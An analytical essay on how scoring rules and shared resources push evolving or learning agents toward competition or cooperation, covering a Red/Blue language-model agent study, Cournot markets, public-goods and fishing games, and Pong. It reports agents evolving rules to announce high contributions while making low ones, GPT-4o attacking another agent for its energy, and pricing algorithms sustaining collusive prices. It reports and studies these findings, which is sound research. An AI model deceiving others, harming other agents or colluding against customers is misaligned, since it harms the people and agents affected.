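In the next run, attacks by a lone agent succeeded 5% of the time instead of 25%, and attacks with an ally next to the target succeeded 60% of the time. Red's average lead fell from −0.27 to −0.663. Kumar and colleagues present this as a way to defend Blue without changing Blue's rules.

The raw scores don't support that reading. Blue averaged 0.56 in the listed generations, down from 0.64 before. The gap widened because Red's score dropped sharply, reaching −0.309 in the fifth generation. Friendly fire is the only negative term in a faction's score, so Red's agents were probably hitting each other. If several of them gathered around a teammate they hadn't recognised, their attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time. The rule may have hurt the attackers badly, but it isn't clear that it protected anyone.

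#### Both sides evolving

When Blue's rules evolved as well, Red's lead averaged −0.005 over 30 generations. Blue was usually ahead in the first 12 generations, and later the lead changed hands. Kumar and colleagues call this a competitive equilibrium, in contrast to the "paralysis" of the pilot runs that collapsed when each side was scored separately.

However, the average lead can be near zero whether both sides are strong or both have collapsed. Blue's listed scores for generations 6, 12 and 18 are −0.054, 0.043 and −0.035, which are hard to distinguish from a collapse towards zero. The two sides' combined score averaged about 0.25 across the listed generations, whereas in the separate-scoring run it never fell below 1.09.

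This resembles the Cournot market, where two lead maximisers destroy all the profit, but lead scoring may not be the main cause. Blue scored only 0.344 in the first generation, after a single revision of its rules, compared with 0.725 at the same point in the run where its rules never changed. The language model may have damaged Blue's evolved rules before any arms race could start, which would also explain why the pilot runs collapsed under a different scoring method.

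Kumar and colleagues also report the end of this run inconsistently. In one place, Blue finishes on 0.191 with Red 0.192 ahead, which puts Red on 0.383. In another, 0.192 is Red's score. Their list of scores by generation agrees with the first version. The discrepancy changes the 30-generation average by less than 0.01, but it affects whether Red clearly won the last generation or nearly tied with Blue.

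The raw scores in general are also in question. With the weights that Kumar and colleagues give, the lowest possible score should be −0.2, for a faction that builds nothing, loses everyone and has the maximum friendly-fire rate of 1, but they report several lower scores, including −0.367 for Blue. Either the friendly-fire rate could exceed 1 or the program used a different formula.

#### When Red sees more than Blue

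The largest leads came from giving the sides different information. When both sides could see the action logs of all six agents, Blue was ahead on average until generation 24, and Red finished 0.267 ahead. When Red could see all six logs but Blue could see only its own three, Red was ahead in 25 of the 30 generations. Its lead peaked at 0.503 in generation 20 and finished at 0.415.

A faction would plausibly struggle to revise its rules against attackers it can't observe. The 25 generations as a whole are better evidence for this than the final lead, which was only 0.15 higher than in the run with equal information. That difference is small compared with the change within the unequal run, where the lead fell from 0.503 to 0.111 between generations 20 and 25.

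The peak may have another explanation. Blue's score in that generation was exactly 0.000, as it was in generation 25. Red could have killed all of Blue's agents before they deposited anything, but Blue's rules could also have failed to load, which produced zero scores in two of the study's other runs.

### When selection favours a lead by itself

Lead scoring includes the opponent's score in each agent's fitness formula. Selection can have a similar effect even when an agent's fitness counts only its own results, because agents compete for places in the next generation. If an agent harms one of its competitors for those places, it improves its own chance of reproducing.

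In the earlier example, the two firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If a random change makes Firm 1 produce 5, it earns 15, less than before, but Firm 2 earns only 12. If the more profitable firm's rule then replaces the other's, both firms produce 5, even though the change lowered Firm 1's profit. The same process then takes both firms from 5 to 6.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this argument against Milton Friedman's well-known defence of economic theory, which held that economists may treat firms as profit maximisers because market competition eliminates the others. Schaffer showed that this defence can fail when firms are large enough to affect the market. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers its profit-maximising rivals' chances more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Biologists call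 such behaviour spite when an animal harms itself in order to harm another more.

A year earlier, Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, had shown that evolution in finite populations favours spiteful behaviour in general, and that the effect is stronger in smaller populations. When members meet in pairs, the reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that everyone in a population of $N$ plays strategy $s$ except for one mutant, which plays $m$. Write $\pi(m,s)$ for what the mutant earns against an ordinary member and $\pi(s,m)$ for what that member earns against the mutant. The mutant always faces ordinary members, while each ordinary member has one mutant among its $N-1$ possible opponents. So the mutant does better than the others if

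$$\pi(m,s) > \frac{\pi(s,m) + (N-2)\,\pi(s,s)}{N-1}.$$

Moving the first term on the right to the other side gives

$$\pi(m,s) - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\pi(s,m) > \frac{N-2}{N-1}\,\pi(s,s).$$

The fitness formula is $S_{\text{own}} - \lambda \cdot S_{\text{opp}}$, where $\lambda = 1/(N-1)$ and $N$ is the population size. In a population of two, λ is 1, so selection has the same effect as scoring each side on its lead. With 11 members, λ is 0.1, and with 1,001 it is 0.001, because a mutant that harms one opponent at a time leaves nearly all its competitors unharmed.

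#### Imitation in a shared market

The harm isn't diluted in this way if all members share one market, because a firm that produces more lowers the price for every rival at once. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) studied firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last round and occasionally choose an output at random. In the long run, they all produce the competitive output, at which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. With two firms and no costs, each produces 6, as under lead scoring.

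Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, explain why output moves towards the competitive level when firms copy whichever firm earns the most. As long as the price is above the cost of a unit, every unit sold brings a profit, so the firm that sells the most earns the most and the others copy it. If the price is below that cost, the firm that produces the least loses the least, so the others copy it instead. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to a wider class of games that includes contests for a prize and the use of a common resource.

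In theory the result is fragile. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, it can move to a less competitive output and still be the most profitable, so the others copy its output even though its lower costs explain its success. Apesteguia and colleagues showed that in this case, when firms can adjust output in fine enough steps, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time in the long run.

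They then tested this on 45 students, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. A group would have earned the most if each student had produced 20. The profit-maximising equilibrium was 30 each, and at 40 each nobody earned anything from sales. The students didn't know how their earnings were calculated, but they saw what the others in their group chose and earned. Their average output was 34.1 when all three had equal costs and 34.7 when one of them got a fixed bonus. In both cases the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40% below the profit-maximising equilibrium.

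So the students behaved as if relative success mattered, and the cost difference that undermines the theory had no visible effect on their behavior. But the experiment gave them little to learn from except each other's results. *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, a 2024 article, reports newer experiments in which feedback affected play in three- and four-player games but not in two-player games. The algebra for pairwise contests might suggest the opposite, since the pressure there is strongest with two players. People in pairs may learn in some way other than copying the winner.

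#### One gene pool or two

Red and Blue reproduce in separate pools. A candidate list of Red rules survives if it has higher fitness than other Red lists, and harming Blue doesn't lower the fitness of those rivals. Sims also kept his two species separate, and so does the attacker-defender loop that O'Reilly and colleagues describe. When the pools are separate, the spite that Schaffer described gives no selective advantage, so designers who want opposition must get it from the environment or write it into the fitness function.

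Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, tested this distinction with a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm. Firms converged on the competitive output when they all drew their output rules from one shared pool, and on the profit-maximising equilibrium when each firm had its own pool. The market and the profit calculation were the same in both versions.

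In the shared pool, the rule "produce 5" competes with the rule "produce 4", which another firm is using in the same market. "Produce 5" spreads because it earns 15 while "produce 4" earns 12. With a private pool, Firm 1 tries each rule in turn against the same Firm 2. "Produce 5" then earns 15 and "produce 4" earns 16, so "produce 4", the profit-maximising rule, spreads.

Separate pools don't always have this effect. *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (Arifovic and Maschek, 2006) re-examined Vriend's comparison because Arifovic had earlier found that both kinds of learning lead to the competitive output. According to *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007), Arifovic and Maschek traced the difference to the details of Vriend's algorithm and to the firms' cost structure. Vallee and Yildizoglu's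 own analysis supports the central contrast, finding that separate pools can settle on the profit-maximising equilibrium under certain conditions, while a shared pool cannot.

One such condition is how a firm scores rules it hasn't tried. Suppose Firm 1 produced 4 at a price of 4, then estimates what "produce 5" would have earned at the same price. It gets 20, but the true figure is 15 because the extra output would have lowered the price. Repeated, this mistake pushes output up to the competitive level without any spite. To find out what separate pools select for, a designer has to play each candidate against the opponent rather than estimate its score from a game another candidate played.

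### Sabotage for a prize

Employers create similar incentives when they pay for rank. In a rank-order tournament, such as a contest for promotion, the worker with the higher output gets the larger prize. A worker can win by producing more or by making a colleague produce less. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that firms can benefit from keeping pay differences small in such cases because this reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, even though it may disappoint their best workers.

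An invented example shows the trade-off. Let $v$ be the value to a worker of one more unit of lead, which rises with the gap between the prizes. Effort $x$ raises the worker's own output by $x$ and costs the worker $x^2/2$. Sabotage $y$ lowers the colleague's output by $ky$ and costs $y^2/2$, where $k$ measures how effective sabotage is compared with effort. The worker gains most by choosing $x = v$ and $y = kv$. If both workers do this, each one's output is $v(1-k^2)$, and what remains after the costs of effort and sabotage is

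$$v(1-k^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2(1+k^2).$$

This is highest when $v = (1-k^2)/(1+k^2)$. If sabotage is impossible, $k$ is 0 and the best value of $v$ is 1. If sabotage is half as effective as effort, the best value is 0.6, so the employer should make a lead worth 40% less. If the two are equally effective, the best value is 0, because sabotage cancels all the extra effort that a prize produces.

Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010) reached a stronger conclusion for teams in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, also from a theoretical model. In the model, workers sabotage each other to get the owner to adopt a pay scheme that suits them better. The owner can remove that incentive by committing to pay everyone the same, even if the workers differ in ability and contribute different amounts. The owner benefits, and under plausible circumstances nobody is worse off.

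Shrinking a prize weakens the incentives to work and to sabotage, since both depend on $v$, but lowering the coupling weight $\lambda$ weakens only the incentive to sabotage. If each worker's reward is $v$ times the worker's own output minus $\lambda v$ times the colleague's, effort stays at $v$ while sabotage falls to $\lambda kv$. The designer of a fitness function can choose any $\lambda$ from 0 (separate scoring) to 1 (lead scoring), but an employer who pays by rank can't, because a promotion depends only on who is ahead.

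## Does a shared resource make agents compete or cooperate?

In the two-firm market, neither firm's profit formula includes the other's profit, but each firm's output changes what the other earns because both sell at the same price. Any shared resource, such as fish, apples, server time or a pot of money, can likewise make one agent's score depend on what the others do, even when agents are scored separately.

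A shared resource can make agents rivals or give them a reason to help each other, depending on whether one agent's action leaves less or more for the others.

### Taking from a stock and paying into a pot

Suppose Red and Blue divide 900 units of food that won't grow back, and each wants as much as it can get. Every unit Red takes is one that Blue can't have. The common-interest part of the game, half the sum of their payoffs, is 450 however they divide the food, so the game is zero-sum under separate scoring, like Reynolds's game of tag. If there is more food than the two can carry away, the interaction channel closes, because what one takes doesn't affect how much the other can get.

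In a public goods game, the players pay into a pot instead. Each of $N$ players starts with $e$ units and contributes some amount $c_i$. The game multiplies the pot by $m$ and splits it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing, so player $i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{m}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j.$$

As Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, this is a dilemma when $m$ lies between 1 and $N$, because the group gains from every contribution when $m > 1$, but the contributor gets back less than it put in when $m < N$.

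In this example, six players have 100 units each, and the pot is multiplied by 1.5. Each unit in the pot becomes 1.5 units, split equally, so every player gets 0.25. The table assumes that players contribute everything or nothing.

| Contributors | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 600 |
| 1 | 150 | 25 | 125 | 650 |
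| 3 | 450 | 75 | 175 | 750 |
| 5 | 750 | 125 | 225 | 850 |
| 6 | 900 | 150 | – | 900 |

If one player stops paying while the other five continue, that player goes from 150 to 225 and each of the others drops from 150 to 125. The players therefore disagree about who should pay, but all six prefer the bottom row to the top one, which could never happen with the food.

Now let the players form two factions of three, each counting its members' money together. If the factions contribute $R$ and $B$ in total, the common-interest part $C$ and the opposed part $O$ are

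$$C = 300 + \frac{m-1}{2}(R+B), \qquad O = \frac{B-R}{2},$$

and Red ends with $C+O$ while Blue ends with $C-O$. One more unit from Red changes Red's total by $m/2 - 1$. At a multiplier of 1.5 Red loses 0.25, at 2 it breaks even, and at 3 it gains 0.5. A faction therefore has a reason to free-ride only while the multiplier is below 2, although a single player looking after itself would free-ride at anything below 6. Under lead scoring $C$ drops out. Each unit Red pays in then costs it one unit of lead at any multiplier, so both factions do best by paying nothing.

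### Blue and Red share a pot

Kumar and colleagues ran this game for 20 rounds at a time with three Blue and three Red language-model agents. In each round, an agent could contribute part of its money, broadcast a message, rest, or punish another agent, paying 0.3 for every unit the target lost. Blue's starting rules required contributions of at least 60% and punishment for persistent free-riders. Red's normally limited contributions to 15% and recommended announcing high contributions while making low ones. Over 30 generations, the search revised each faction's rules to raise that faction's own score.

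| Generation | Blue's score | Red's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.177 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.609 | 0.398 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.441 | 1.223 |
| 15 | 0.792 | 0.541 | 1.333 |
| 20 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 1.589 |
| 30 | 0.777 | 0.782 | 1.559 |

Kumar and colleagues write that the shared pot creates "zero-sum strategic pressure" without any change to the scoring. In their account, Red had to learn to contribute enough to avoid punishment, and Blue had to learn that punishment keeps contributions high.

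The scores don't look like a zero-sum game. Each faction's fitness here is its own score, so in a zero-sum game the sum in the last column would stay constant, but it nearly tripled. Between generations 10 and 30, Red gained 0.341 while Blue lost only 0.005. Kumar and colleagues treated a much smaller variation in the sum as evidence against a zero-sum game on the grid.

Near parity doesn't show that two opposing forces had come into balance, either. The scoring equation is the same as in the grid, but nobody can die in this game, so the survival term is always at its maximum and the highest possible score is 0.8. Both factions finished within 0.025 of that score. Runs with multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 3 also finished close to it, with final scores between 0.767 and 0.800. Two factions this close to the maximum will have similar scores whether or not either is holding the other back.

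Money doesn't appear in the score, which is a simpler explanation for the agreement across multipliers than Kumar and colleagues' view that the shared pot itself produces the equilibrium. If the factions had been responding to money, something should have changed around a multiplier of 2, where contributing stops being a loss for a faction of three. The productivity term measures use of the pot, and the penalty term, which counted friendly fire on the grid, here counts free-riding within the faction. A Red agent that keeps its money gets no credit for it and raises the penalty. So the equation as written rewards the free-riders for giving up free-riding, whether or not Blue punishes them. Kumar and colleagues report neither contribution rates nor punishments, so it's hard to say how much Blue's punishment added.

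Some of the reported scores don't fit the equation. If productivity were a single figure for the whole pot, the factions' scores could differ only through the penalty, by at most 0.2. They differ by 0.341 in generation 10 of the main run and by 0.645 in another run. That other run also has Red scores of 0.805, 0.816 and 0.823, above the supposed maximum, and Kumar and colleagues don't explain them. The program may have given credit for something else, such as money held. That would weaken the argument about the ceiling, though no reported score in the four ordinary runs exceeds 0.800. The argument from the rising sum doesn't depend on the equation.

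The odd scores come from the run in which Kumar and colleagues rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score. Blue averaged 0.198 over the 21 generations that produced valid results, and the other nine returned zeros because of broken rules. The shared pot gave Red a way to affect Blue's score but didn't determine how Red would use it, since the same pot also went with two scores near 0.78.

The search itself seems to have played little part in Blue's collapse. Blue was already at 0.178 in the first generation, and Red's fitness was slightly lower at the end than at the beginning. Kumar and colleagues had changed Red's starting rules along with its reward, so that Red began by never contributing and punishing only Blue's cooperators. Blue's own starting rules may also have played a part. In the main run, they had Blue's agents cut their contributions when the group average fell below 30%. If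 all Blue agents contribute 60% and all Red agents contribute nothing, the average is exactly 30%, so one Blue agent contributing slightly less would be enough to make Blue's agents start cutting their contributions.

Red's own score in this run was between 0.784 and 0.823 in the generations that Kumar and colleagues list, at least as high as the 0.782 it ended with in the main run. If those figures are right, a Red scored only on itself could have suppressed Blue without lowering its own score. Red may have ended up cooperating in the main run because its search started closer to cooperation.

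### When restraint leaves more for later

Leibo and colleagues found the opposite outcome under separate rewards in the Gathering game, where agents shot at each other more often when apples were scarce. In their hunting game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents learned to hunt together, and did so more often as the bonus for a joint catch grew.

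Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where coordinating with a partner is harder to learn than hunting alone. In both games the more capable agents learned the harder skill, and the environment determined whether that skill was attacking or cooperating.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also uses Cleanup, a game in which agents share a resource that depends on their contributions. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. An agent that maximizes only its own reward picks apples and leaves the cleaning to others, which harms them even though it uses no weapon.

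In Gathering, each apple grows back after a fixed time, however many the agents have picked. An agent that holds back therefore saves nothing for later, and patience only made agents more aggressive. With fish or forests, by contrast, the amount that grows back depends on how much is left, so a patient agent has a reason to take less.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a resource of this second sort in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity, and each was told to keep its own supply going. They couldn't communicate or attack. Together they needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. When the maximum refill was at least 11 kWh, all three model families kept the reserve healthy. When it was 9.17 kWh, the models drained the reserve almost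 completely in 29 of 30 runs.

The decline speeds up as the reserve empties. The reserve regains 9.17 kWh a day when it holds 30 kWh, about 8.1 when it holds 20, and only about 5.1 when it holds 10. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the four households could have held it at 30 kWh by using a combined 1.83 kWh less a night, a cut of less than 5% in each household's nightly demand.

Self-interest doesn't explain why the language models failed to preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would preserve it if each round counted 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, the households would drain it, much as the language models did. The models may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for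 Google's Gemini model but not for the GPT and Grok models.

### When there isn't enough for everyone

In the energy experiment, a small sacrifice by each household would have been enough. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) also includes a shortage that small sacrifices by every agent could not fix. Five language-model agents fish in one lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units per round. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

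| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Runs where nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% |

In the middle row, agents can save just enough from early surpluses to cover the later deficit. In the bottom row, the lake can feed four agents but not five, so without savings from earlier rounds, an agent can keep its place only if another loses its place.

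Rehm then let the agents write laws and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75% in the rich lake, but this gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The share stayed at 5% in the middle case and reached only 2.5% in the worst. The agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom passed such a law. Giving them a treasury of 100 units restored enough slack for a solution that suited everybody. The share in the worst case rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs.

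Some models attack when there is no food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and nothing to eat. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, two Gemini models in 50%, and the other five models never. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, although the energy at stake was the same.

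Nobody trained these agents on a score in the simulation. They already had their dispositions when it began, so the results are weaker evidence than Leibo's about what selection would produce. Scarcity also doesn't harm every agent. In *The Energy Society* (2026), cutting the number of paid jobs from 12 to 6 per round made the larger models stay active for less time, but the small ones stayed active and two of them did better in the cooperative setting, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to spot.

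### Crowding without hostility

Agents can also waste a shared resource by all making the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 language-model agents submit jobs to two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round. Server A could process six and server B two, and every agent learned that A was working again after being down. In all 24 runs that used Claude Haiku 5.5 and included a description of how A could recover, all nine agents chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused.

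An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of success there and certain success at B. So it was in each agent's interest to spread out, but the agents had identical prompts and no information about which of them should move. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With two other models, the groups completed more jobs when every agent had a different number than when all had the same one.

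Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that more sophisticated agents overload a shared resource more often than simpler ones when it can serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it can serve more. The comparison is uneven, however, because his simplest agents use the resource at random, with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, while his language models never learn the capacity. The simplest agents may do better under scarcity because their probability is set from the capacity.

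### Contributions and group size

Language models differ as much in how much they contribute to a shared pot as in how much they take from a shared stock. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round, multiplied their contributions by 1.6, and let them join a group whose members could punish and reward each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride, but the average contribution of o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as they increased its reasoning. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so the agents also had to choose one.

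Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to the evolutionary setting in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three language models write strategies under either selfish or public-spirited instructions, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. The table shows the population's eventual welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

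| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a multiplied pot | 65% | 4% |
| Harvesting a stock that regrows | 91% | 15% |

The pot's multiplier was 2 in both columns. A contributor gets back half of what it contributes in a group of 4, and about 3% in a group of 64. In either case, a free-rider earns more than the contributors in its group. But some groups of 4 will by chance contain only contributors, and these earn far more than groups of free-riders, so other users copy them. In groups of 64 this almost never happens, and selfish instructions took over.

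### Sellers who share a market

Customers are a shared resource too. A seller that undercuts its rival takes some of its customers, but both earn more if both keep prices high. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that each learned only from its own profit, and found that prices settled well above the competitive level. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both returned to the high price. They interpreted this as learned punishment, which would make undercutting unprofitable.

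Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, the sellers averaged 0.668. The same "punishment" followed when they forced a seller to raise its price, even though raising a price doesn't undercut the other seller. They also calculated that the best deviation against each partner would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers had stopped experimenting before they found a profitable way to undercut, rather than being deterred by punishment.

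When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired sellers from different runs, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.134. So each original pair had learned an arrangement that worked only between those two sellers, rather than a general habit of cooperating with rivals.

Whether sellers compete also depends on how they learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work in which sellers that learn only from prices they have charged can stay close to the monopoly price, while sellers that also estimate the profit from other prices compete. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), enough random experimentation also removes the effect, and there is little evidence that real firms use this learning method much. Real pricing software can still raise prices through some mechanism. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations whose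 margins rose when two local rivals both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

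## What happens between full cooperation and full opposition?

The two-firm market isolates the effect of the coupling weight λ. Suppose each firm maximises its own profit minus λ times its rival's. Firm 1's best output then satisfies $12 - 2q_1 - q_2 + \lambda q_2 = 0$, and when both firms choose their best output, each produces $12/(3-\lambda)$.

| λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
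|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a team) | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 17.6 |
| 0 (separate scoring) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 (lead scoring) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Output rises smoothly from team scoring through separate scoring to lead scoring, but most of the lost profit comes after separate scoring. Each firm loses 2 units of profit up to that point and another 16 beyond it.

In the shared pot, unlike the market, a player's best contribution jumps from nothing to everything at a single value of λ. With six players and a multiplier of 1.5, a player that pays in one unit loses a net 0.75 and gives each of the other five 0.25. Paying is worthwhile only if the player values the others' money at more than 60% of its own, so λ has to be below −0.6. Every unit paid in has the same return, so they all become worthwhile at once. In the market, each extra unit lowers the price and is worth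 a little less than the one before.

### Pong, from rivals to partners

Both gradual and sudden changes appeared in an early deep reinforcement learning experiment with the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play the game. Each was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much future reward each action will bring. An agent lost 1 point when it missed the ball and received ρ when its opponent missed.

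If an agent's score is minus the number of balls it misses, its reward is $S_{\text{own}} - \rho \cdot S_{\text{opp}}$, so ρ is the coupling weight λ. When ρ is 1, an agent's reward is its score minus its opponent's. At 0, the reward depends only on the agent's own misses, and at −1, both agents lose a point whenever either one misses.

| ρ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
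|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Serving is the simplest behavior to explain. The agent that has just scored must press a button to put the ball back in play. When ρ is zero or negative, no rally can give it a positive reward, so its best strategy is never to serve. The game then restarts only when one of the agent's occasional random actions happens to press the button, which takes a little over 400 frames on average.

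When ρ is positive, an agent that wins the next point with probability $p$ gains an average of $p\rho - (1-p)$ by serving. This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.67 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.25. Evenly matched agents should therefore have tended to avoid serving when ρ was much below 1, unless serving gives a big advantage. They may have served anyway because deep Q-networks tend to overestimate future reward. At ρ = 1, both agents usually predicted a future reward of about 0.5, although evenly matched players should expect about zero.

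Rallies were shortest in the middle of the range. At ρ = 0 an agent earns nothing when its opponent misses, but the miss ends a rally that the agent might have lost, so it still benefits from shots that are hard to return, even though the two agents are scored separately. The drop between 0.5 and 0.25 may also reflect a lack of practice, because all the agents trained for the same number of frames and those that delayed serving spent more of them waiting.

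A rough calculation suggests why cooperation then arrived so suddenly. Suppose two equal players are in a rally and ρ is negative. A shot that the opponent can't return brings ρ at once. A safe shot prolongs the rally, which later ends with a miss by either player, for an average reward of $(\rho-1)/2$. Because that loss comes later, the agent discounts it by some factor δ below 1. The safe shot is better if

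$$\delta < \frac{2\rho}{\rho - 1},$$

which is 0.4 at ρ = −0.25, 0.67 at −0.5 and 0.86 at −0.75. The longer the agents' rallies usually last, the smaller δ is. Long rallies therefore make safe shots worthwhile, and safe shots make rallies long. With that kind of feedback, a small change in ρ can take the agents from six bounces to hundreds.

The shots changed more gradually. As ρ fell from 0.25 to −0.5, the agents hit the ball straighter and straighter, with wall bounces falling from 1.11 to 0.38, while rallies grew by less than two bounces.

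The last two averages don't describe a typical rally. Tampuu and colleagues saw the agents sometimes move both paddles to the top edge and pass the ball horizontally between them, almost without end. At the edge, a random move can push a paddle in only one direction, and the agent corrects it on the next step. The agents found this arrangement in only some rallies, which is why the spreads are so large.

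Tampuu and colleagues seem to have trained one pair of agents for each value of ρ. The spreads come from ten test games per pair, so they don't measure how much a second pair would have differed. The unexplained peak in wall bounces at ρ = 0.25 could therefore be a quirk of one pair. The researchers also suspect that a learning method with less overestimation would have produced cooperation at higher values of ρ. The position of the jump would then depend on the algorithm as well as the game.

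### The coupling weight as an angle

Psychologists study the same weight in people under the name social value orientation (SVO), meaning how much a person cares about someone else's payoff relative to their own. They express it as an angle. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use it to set the reward of learning agents:

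$$\hat r = r_{\text{own}}\cos\theta + \bar r_{\text{others}}\sin\theta,$$

where $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other agents. Dividing by cos θ gives the fitness formula with λ = −tan θ. The labels in the table come from a diagram in *Social Propensities* (2017).

| Scoring | λ | Angle θ | Psychological label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other's score, to be raised | – | 90° | Altruistic |
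| Joint score | −1 | 45° | Prosocial |
| Separate scoring | 0 | 0° | Individualistic |
| Lead scoring | 1 | −45° | Competitive |
| Pure-adversary scoring | no finite value | −90° | Sadistic |

Unlike λ, the angle has an ordinary value for pure-adversary scoring, so an experimenter can move there from lead scoring in even steps. The halfway point, −67.5°, corresponds to a λ of about 2.4.

Questionnaires measure the angle on a slightly different scale. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011), people divide money between themselves and a stranger six times, and their choices give an angle. Because of the options offered, someone who always maximises their lead over the stranger scores −16° rather than −45°. Across this and two older questionnaires, about 59% of people were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. The angle was stable when people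 retook the test (correlation 0.915), but it correlated only weakly with whether they cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma (0.239). What people do in a game also depends on what they expect from the other player.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on three two-player games. Agents with higher angles collected more of the cooperative resource. The researchers then added an agent at 90° and moved to a five-player game about eating mushrooms. A red mushroom rewards only the eater, a green one rewards everyone, and a blue one rewards everyone except the eater. An orange one takes 0.1 points from the eater, freezes it for 15 steps, and may destroy red mushrooms. Agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, while those with low or negative angles ate red and even orange ones.

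The most competitive setting, −15°, corresponds to a λ of only 0.27, so these experiments stop well short of lead scoring. They also don't completely isolate the effect of the weight, because agents with different angles played together in half of the training episodes, so each agent's behaviour partly reflects the agents it trained with.

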